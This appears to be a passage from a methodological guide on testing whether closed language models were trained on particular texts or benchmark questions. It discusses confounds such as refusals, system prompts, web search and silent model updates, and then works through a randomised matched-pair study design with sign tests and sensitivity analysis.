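Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions about old articles and 10% of the questions about new ones, and half of its answers in each group are right. It then scores 45% on the old articles and 5% on the new ones, and the 40-point gap comes entirely from how often it answers. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.7% of the questions about events before its first drop and 95.1% of those about events after its second.

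Leaving out the refusals does not solve this, because a model may refuse mainly the questions it would get wrong. Making the model choose one of four options, as Li and colleagues do, removes part of the problem. But *TiEBe* (2025), a benchmark of notable world events, found unusually high refusal rates for the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 even on events before its stated cutoff. If a model refuses to discuss an article, the newspaper learns little about whether the developer used it.

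Post-training also changes the probabilities of ordinary text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code. After a single pass, they could detect the change more than half the time from how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs. Membership scores measured before and after an update therefore may not be comparable, even though most of the average trace of training remained after post-training in the OLMo 2 experiment.

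### Web search and hidden instructions

A product that searches the web cannot supply an unexposed condition. If the newspaper asks about an article from last week, the product can find it and put it in the model's prompt, so the model can quote it whether or not the developer trained on it. The same applies to the control articles, so the comparison no longer tests whether the developer trained on the newspaper's articles. Telling the product not to search helps only if the investigator can confirm that it did not search. A request through the API with no search tool is safer.

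Apps also add a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions that users may not see. In Anthropic's tests on political requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view in 41.4% of cases through the API with no added instructions, and in 60.2% on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed. A system prompt can also contain facts from after the cutoff, as Paleka and colleagues warn. An investigator who tests one model in an app and another through an API could mistake either effect for a difference in training.

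### Checking whether the model has changed

Providers retire old models, sometimes in the middle of a study. *FutureBench* (2026) tested models on events before and after their cutoffs, but Claude 3.7 was no longer available by the first test, so the benchmark has only half the comparison for that model.

A model's name may also be an *alias*, which the provider can point at different versions. A *snapshot* is a fixed version and is the better choice for an experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Chat* describes an alias for whichever GPT-5.2 snapshot ChatGPT uses. Snapshots often have a date in their names, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model's default snapshot is called "gpt-6-astra".

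Repeating the same prompts throughout a study can reveal changes the provider does not announce. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) put the same questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days. Three of the services changed during that time with little or no trace in the interface. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave its cutoff as January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026, and its political judgments shifted on exactly those days.

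The two daily runs used identical prompts, so the difference between them measures ordinary randomness. For the Claude and Gemini models, it was 0.27 to 0.39 points on a scale from −5 to +5. Answers from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this additional difference mostly to question order, which he changed every day. A baseline prompt should therefore stay the same, including the order of its parts, or the investigator may mistake her own change for one made by the provider.

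Gao and colleagues offer a formal test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The investigator collects several answers to each prompt on two occasions. She compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same character. If S is the average count, the distance between the old and new answers is

D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 · S(old, new).

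Suppose two old answers agree at 30 positions on average, two new ones at 32, and an old and a new one at 21. Then D = 30 + 32 − 2 × 21 = 20. If the model had not changed, old and new answers would be as alike as two answers from the same day, and D would be close to zero. The investigator shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates D each time to find out how large it can get by chance.

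Gao and colleagues first tried this on open models they had altered themselves, either by storing the weights less precisely or by adding a hidden watermark to the output. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% when it compared tokens. Its power was lower when it compared characters, which is often all an outsider can do.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. The answers from one company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the published model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

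A closed model has no published weights, so the investigator has to use the answers she collected on the first day as the reference. (*DiFR* (2025) describes another test, but it does not suit closed models because it needs token probabilities from a local copy of the model.) A significant result shows that the answers changed but not why. A result near zero is weaker evidence, because the baseline prompts may miss a narrow change. For example, if a provider adds a filter against reciting news articles, the model's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs might stay the same. The baseline should therefore include prompts like those in the experiment.

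### The claim that GPT-4 forgot prime numbers

Comparing two fixed versions of a model can still mislead, as a 2023 dispute shows. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

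Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tested 500 composite numbers (numbers with divisors other than 1 and themselves), the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". The default answer had changed, but they saw no evidence that the model had lost an ability.

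Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in a revision that October. Their published breakdown of the answers gives these figures:

| Version | Primes correct | Composites correct | All 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

When a test has equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so a change in its default answer can't be mistaken for a change in skill. On such a test, GPT-4's drop shrinks from 95 points to 33. That is still large, and it seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's view that all the versions were equally bad.

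The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 82% of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A rule that checked only those three divisors and called everything else prime would score about 91% on the revised test, better than GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so checking for small factors would not help. The March version may have been able to spot easy divisors but not to test whether a number was prime. A balanced test therefore also needs items that look alike, just as a membership test needs members and non-members of similar style and difficulty.

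The prompt was not really matched either, although its wording was identical. It told the model to think step by step, but the June version ignored this and wrote about 4 characters per answer, compared with an average of 638 for the March version. Without that instruction, accuracy fell by only 8.6 points, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June, so most of the original drop depended on whether the model showed its working when asked.

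Researchers also disagree about the quality of the models' working. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers and judged the logic mostly sound, while Narayanan and Kapoor found that in most cases the models listed possible divisors without trying them. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same ability. An investigator comparing two versions should therefore try several wordings, because a gap that appears with only one may reflect how the versions respond to that wording.

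The same mistakes can produce a false sign of contamination. If most old benchmark questions have the answer "yes" and most new ones have the answer "no", a model that tends to answer "yes" will do better on the old questions even if it was never trained on them.

### Older versions and sibling models as controls

Outsiders can't obtain a copy of the target model trained without the suspect text, so investigators sometimes use a related model instead. The closest they can get is an older version released before the article appeared, which cannot have trained on it unless the developer updated that version later. But the older version is usually weaker and has had different post-training, so it may respond differently to the same prompt, as versions of GPT-4 did when asked about prime numbers.

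A smaller model from the same release shares more with the target, usually including the stated cutoff and probably many of the data sources. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family generally gave more similar answers than models of the same size from different families. Their test always distinguished models from different families, but it distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

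Shared data sources are also the main weakness of a sibling as a control. If the developer trained the whole family on the newspaper's archive, the sibling was exposed to it too. Exposure could also spread between models, because developers train some models on text generated by other models. Anthropic lists such synthetic data among its sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but does not name the models that generated it.

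A sibling model that shows no effect may simply have memorised less, which was one of the difficulties with GPT-4o Mini in the O'Reilly study. Pęzik and colleagues' tests of two Google Gemma 3 models give an idea of the size of this problem, because both models have the same stated cutoff, August 2024, and were tested on the same questions.

| Model | Average score before the last measured drop | Average score after it | Difference |
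|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

If Google trained both models on much the same news, the same exposure made less than a third as much difference in the smaller one. The smaller model's last measured drop also came four months earlier, in January 2024 instead of May. A test sensitive enough to detect exposure in the larger model could easily miss it in the smaller one.

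Suppose a test detects exposure in 20% of small models that trained on an archive, and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that did not. A negative result then occurs 80% of the time with exposure and 95% of the time without it. After a negative result, an investigator who initially put the probability that the small model was exposed at 50% should lower it only to 46%. Widely copied Wikipedia pages, which both models almost certainly trained on, could serve as a positive control.

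If both siblings show the effect, either the developer trained both on the archive or the control articles are harder for some other reason. An older version from before the suspect articles appeared can help separate these explanations through the same difference-in-differences comparison used for benchmark questions.

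## A study designed step by step

Older versions and sibling models are imperfect controls because they differ from the target in more than their training data. A team that writes its own questions can get a much better control by randomly choosing which ones to publish online. Suppose a team writes 400 exam questions, sorts them into 200 pairs, and flips a coin for each pair to decide which question to publish and which to keep private. A year later, a company releases a closed model, and the team tests it on all 400 questions. The numbers about this team are invented, but those credited to a named study are real.

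Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* that a true control requires randomisation. They want developers to insert some test questions into their own training data at known rates. An outsider can only randomise what they post on the web, and the developer may never collect it.

### The claim and the unit

The team first writes down the claim it will test: publishing a question makes this model more likely to answer it correctly. This is narrower than "the company trained on our exam". If a student copies the published questions to a forum and the company trains on the forum, the claim can be true even if the company never visited the team's site. The claim covers every route from publication to the model, so the objection by Zhang and colleagues that publishing a text changes other texts on the web does not matter here.

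The claim also covers only the advantage of the published questions over the private ones. If training on the exam teaches the model a general skill, its answers to the private questions improve too, and the comparison misses that shared improvement. In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues found little such carry-over. Models trained on part of a test set did no better on the questions left out, apart from small gains on two benchmarks, and did worse on a third, WinoGrande. But the fine-tuning experiment on murder mysteries produced a large carry-over, so the team can't assume it will be small.

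The unit of analysis is the pair. The model may answer each question many times, but each coin flip provides only one independent comparison.

### Matching the questions

The two questions in a pair should have the same topic and similar difficulty. To measure difficulty, the team uses open models that it downloaded before anyone wrote the questions. These models cannot have trained on the exam, and because they run on the team's own computers, no provider receives the questions. Each model answers every question 20 times. Within each topic, the team sorts the questions by their average share of correct answers and pairs neighbours, as Banaei and colleagues did with documents. If four algebra questions have shares of 35%, 40%, 70% and 75%, the first two form one pair and the last two another.

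The two questions in a pair can also be too alike. WinoGrande consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that has seen one twin can write the other. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande's test set, including two models that reproduced almost nothing from other benchmarks. If the team paired twins, training on the published question would also help the model answer the private one, and the difference between the two scores would understate the effect of training. Two questions about the French Revolution make a good pair only if knowing the answer to one does not help with the other.

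Poor matching would add noise to the comparison, because the model would more often get one question in a pair right and the other wrong for reasons unrelated to publication. It would not add bias, because the coin flip is equally likely to select the easier or the harder question for publication.

### How many pairs

Let D be the score of the published question minus the score of its private partner. With answers marked right or wrong, D is 1, 0 or −1. Let d be the mean of D divided by its standard deviation. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number of pairs needed is about

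n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)².

The first number is how many standard errors above zero the result must be to pass the test. The second is the extra distance needed for the result to pass four times out of five. Banaei and colleagues measured a d of 0.71 with the exact twin. The formula then gives 12.3, so they needed 13 pairs. At a d of 0.1, it gives 618.5, so a team would need 619 pairs.

An exam is likely to be closer to the second case. Banaei and colleagues had token probabilities and a nearly identical comparison model, while the exam team has only right and wrong answers from one model. If a share q of the pairs disagree (the model gets exactly one of the two questions right) and the expected gain is g, then

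d = g / √(q − g²).

The open models suggest that about 25% of the pairs will disagree, which gives these invented planning figures:

| Gain from publication | d | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.10 | 613 |
| 8 points | 0.16 | 236 |
| 10 points | 0.20 | 149 |
| 20 points | 0.44 | 33 |

With 200 pairs, the smallest gain the team has an 80% chance of detecting is about 8.7 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this the minimum detectable effect and recommends using it to decide whether a test is worth running.

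A single copy of the exam may not produce a gain that large. Wei and colleagues saw accuracy rise on three benchmarks after one copy, but their models had trained on only 100 billion tokens, and a closed model has probably trained on far more. The team can improve its chances by posting the exam on several sites, as long as every site gets the same half.

### Coin flips and checks

The team finishes all 400 questions before choosing which half to publish. It chooses with a random number generator, because people who choose for themselves tend to publish the questions they like best. Nobody edits either half afterwards.

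Next the team runs a blind baseline on the two halves. With 200 questions in each half, the AUC should fall between about 0.44 and 0.56 by chance. Because a fair coin flip assigned the questions, a higher AUC suggests a mistake in handling the files. For example, the team may have copied the published questions back from the website, where the software had changed straight quotation marks to curly ones.

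For a negative control, the team runs the whole analysis on an open model that it downloaded before publication. This model should not be one of those used for matching, because the team chose the pairs to be equally hard for those models. In the example, 49 pairs disagree, 25 in favour of the published question and 24 against, as expected without exposure. Rastogi and colleagues ran the equivalent check on a Pythia model that had never trained on their watermarked benchmarks, and the p-values for four benchmarks were between 0.31 and 0.54.

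For a positive control, the team fine-tunes the same open model on the published half, with answers, and tests it on both halves. This time, 61 pairs favour the published question and 14 favour the private one, which shows that the questions, prompts and marking can reveal exposure. Because fine-tuning leaves an unusually strong trace, the team repeats the control with the exam diluted in more and more ordinary text, to find the dilution at which the effect disappears.

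The published exam and the test should use the same format. Wei and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande questions into the training data as multiple-choice items and then tested them as fill-in-the-blank items. Accuracy on those questions fell as the number of copies rose. A team that mixed formats in this way could wrongly conclude that publishing the exam had no effect or even lowered the score.

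### What querying gives away

If the team sends a private question to an API, the provider could have someone write an answer and add both to the training data of its next model. The two halves would then no longer differ in exposure, and a later test would tend to find nothing. The team therefore sends no private questions to any provider until the target model is released, and it tests older versions that might serve as negative controls on the same day as the target.

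Data-use terms offer some protection. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they did not train on API customers' data by default, but they could train on conversations in their consumer apps, depending on the user's settings. Google made a similar promise for the paid version of its Gemini API, but its terms for the free version allowed it to use prompts to improve its products. Companies revise these terms, so the team should read and save the version in force on the day of the test. A company that promises not to train on data may still keep it. Feedback may have separate rules, so nobody on the team should rate an answer to a private question.

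The team can't check whether a company keeps its promise, so the cautious course is to treat the private half as used up, at least for that company's later models. The team could instead divide the pairs into four batches of 50 and use one for each new release, but this would raise the minimum detectable effect from 8.7 points to about 17.

A model with web access would cause a more serious error. Schaeffer and colleagues describe search-time contamination, in which an AI agent finds benchmark questions and answers online during the test. A model that searched could look up answers to the published half of the exam but not the unpublished half. The coin flips would not prevent this error, because publication really would have caused the better answers. The team therefore uses the API with no search tool.

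### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the first query, the team deposits its plan and a hash of the full exam and the coin flips in a public registry that records the date. The hash reveals nothing about the private questions, but anyone who later receives the files can recompute it and confirm that nobody changed them.

The plan specifies one snapshot of one model and a single statistical test, the one-sided sign test at the 5% level. The model will answer each question five times, and a question counts as right if most of its answers are right. Refusals count as wrong, and the team will not drop any questions. Without such a plan, the team could try several marking rules and report the most impressive result.

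Repeated answers make each score less random. A question that the model gets right 80% of the time counts as right 94% of the time under the majority rule. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly averages its detection scores over eight answers per question. But 1,000 answers to 200 published questions are not independent of each other. The documentation for *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, warns that treating them as independent makes the standard error too small.

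The team sends the 2,000 requests in random order, each in a new conversation, so that if the provider changes the model partway through, the change affects both groups about equally. The team also repeats a few fixed prompts throughout the test to detect such changes.

Testing more models raises the chance of a false positive. If the team tested five models that had never trained on the exam, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 23%. Holm's correction would require the smallest of the five p-values to be below 0.01 for any result to count as significant. The correction in *evalci* covers all the comparisons made, not just the ones a user wants to report.

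Finally, the plan should state which result would count as evidence of no important effect. The exam team might require the whole 95% interval for the gain to lie between −3 and +3 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes equivalence bounds like these before testing whether a model's behaviour has changed. With 200 pairs, the interval will extend about 7 points on either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit within the team's bounds. If the test detects no effect, the team will have to report the result as inconclusive.

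### The result

The invented results for the 200 pairs are:

| | Private question right | Private question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Published question right | 96 | 34 |
| Published question wrong | 18 | 52 |

The model answers 65% of the published questions and 57% of the private ones correctly. The estimated gain is

(34 − 18) / 200 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

The sign test uses only the 52 pairs that disagree. Suppose publication changed none of the model's answers. In each of these pairs, the model would then have got the same question right whichever one the team had published. The coin had an even chance of publishing that question, so the number of pairs in favour of publication follows a binomial distribution with 52 trials and a probability of one half. The one-sided p-value is

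Pr[C ≥ 34] = Σ (52 choose j) / 2⁵², summed over j = 34 … 52,

which is about 0.018. A split of 33 to 19 would also have passed the 5% test, but 32 to 20 would not.

*Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (Wilson, 2026) shows that the coin flips alone justify both the test and the estimate of the gain. The calculation does not assume that the questions in a pair are equally hard, that the model's errors follow a particular pattern, or that the exam is typical of other exams.

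The sign test rejects the hypothesis that publication changed no answers. Showing that publication helped more often than it hurt requires stronger evidence, because training could turn some right answers into wrong ones. Wilson's test for the net effect considers every pattern of help and harm that fits the data and uses the one that is hardest to reject. In this example, the p-value for that pattern is the chance of at least 86 heads in 156 fair coin flips, one for each of the 86 private and 70 published questions that the model got wrong. That chance is about 0.11.

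If the team assumes that publication never turned a right answer into a wrong one, the p-value returns to 0.018. That assumption is reasonable when the exam and the test have the same format, but less so when the formats differ, as the WinoGrande result suggests. The team should state the assumption if it wants to claim a net gain.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons because results that rise and fall together leave less noise in their difference. Here the standard error of the gain is

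√[(52/200 − 0.08²) / 200] = 0.036,

so the approximate 95% interval runs from 1 to 15 points. If the team had ignored the pairs and compared two separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error would have been 0.049, and the p-value would have been about 0.05.

Putting the observed gain back into the power formula is useful for planning the next study, but not for judging this one. An 8-point gain with 26% of pairs disagreeing gives a d of 0.16 and a required sample of 245 pairs. This study had 200, but that shortfall is not a reason to doubt its result. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns against using power at the observed effect to argue that a result is true or false.

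The result is moderate evidence that publication raised the model's accuracy on some of the published questions. A p-value of 0.018 would be unconvincing if it were the lowest of many, so a second exam with new coin flips would be more informative than further analysis of the first.

### The same numbers without coin flips

Suppose the team had instead published the 200 questions its editors liked best and matched each one with a rejected question on the same topic. The model's answers are the same as before, with 34 pairs in favour of the published question and 18 against. The sign test still gives 0.018, but without random selection, nothing guarantees its assumption that either question in a pair is equally likely to come out ahead if publication has no effect. Editors may prefer clearly worded questions, which are easier for any model, and matching on the open models' scores may not fully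 remove that difference.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum devised a way to ask how large such a hidden bias would have to be to explain the result. Let Γ (gamma) be the most that hidden differences could change the odds of one question in a pair being the published one. With a coin flip, Γ is 1. If publication had no effect, then in any pair that disagrees, the question the model got right has a probability of at most Γ/(1 + Γ) of being the published one. The p-value can therefore be no larger than

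Pr[C ≥ 34], where C is binomial with 52 trials and probability Γ/(1 + Γ).

| Hidden odds in favour of the published question (Γ) | Largest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1.00 to 1 (coin flip) | 0.018 |
| 1.10 to 1 | 0.040 |
| 1.15 to 1 | 0.056 |
| 1.25 to 1 | 0.098 |
| 1.50 to 1 | 0.26 |

The p-value rises above 0.05 when Γ is just over 1.13. At 1.15, the model would get the published question right in 53.5% of the disagreeing pairs instead of 50%. That is fewer than two extra pairs out of 52, or a difference in accuracy of about 1.8 points between the two halves. Neither a blind baseline nor a small trial with human test-takers could rule out a mismatch that small.

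Some observational findings are much more robust. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (Hasegawa and Small, 2017) cites Rosenbaum's analysis of heavy smoking and lung cancer, where the hidden odds would have to reach about 6 to 1 before they could explain the result. The paper also reanalyses a study of drivers who had been in collisions, which compared their phone use just before the crash with their use in an earlier period. The finding holds up to odds of 5.53 to 1 when the control is the same time one week earlier, but only up to 2.40 to 1 under a stricter control, the busiest phone day of the previous three.

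Rosenbaum's limit normally applies to the worst pair, which can make it too strict. For example, if the editors rejected a few questions because nobody could answer them, the odds in those pairs would be practically unlimited. Hasegawa and Small prove that for right-or-wrong outcomes, the limit can apply to the average bias across the pairs instead. This would help a study with a large effect, but in this study even an average of 1.15 is too much.

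Adding more pairs would help only up to a point. If the disagreeing pairs kept splitting 34 to 18, no number of pairs could rule out a hidden bias with odds of 34/18, or 1.89 to 1, because a bias of that size would produce the same split on average. Wilson calls such a limit the design sensitivity.

Discarding the questions that seem contaminated does not solve the problem either. Wei, Li and colleagues simulated this with test sets of 500 questions, 30% of them contaminated. When the contaminated questions were chosen at random, the remaining ones gave a fair estimate of the clean score. When the contaminated questions were the hard ones, removing them made the test easier and the estimate too high.

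### Matching the design to the claim

The table sets three common claims beside the weakest design that can support each of them.

| Claim | Weakest design that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This text was in the training data | A random canary in the text, drawn and recorded before publication, or recovery of a long, unpredictable passage from a short prompt | Whether the developer took it from the original site or from a copy |
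| The developer used this collection | Random markers across the collection, or a test of the file's order if its creators shuffled it before publication | How much of the collection the developer used, and where it came from |
| Exposure to the questions inflated this score | Old and new questions of similar difficulty, tested on the target and on an unexposed model of similar ability (difference-in-differences) | Whether a small gap reflects exposure or a slight mismatch in difficulty, which only randomised publication can settle |
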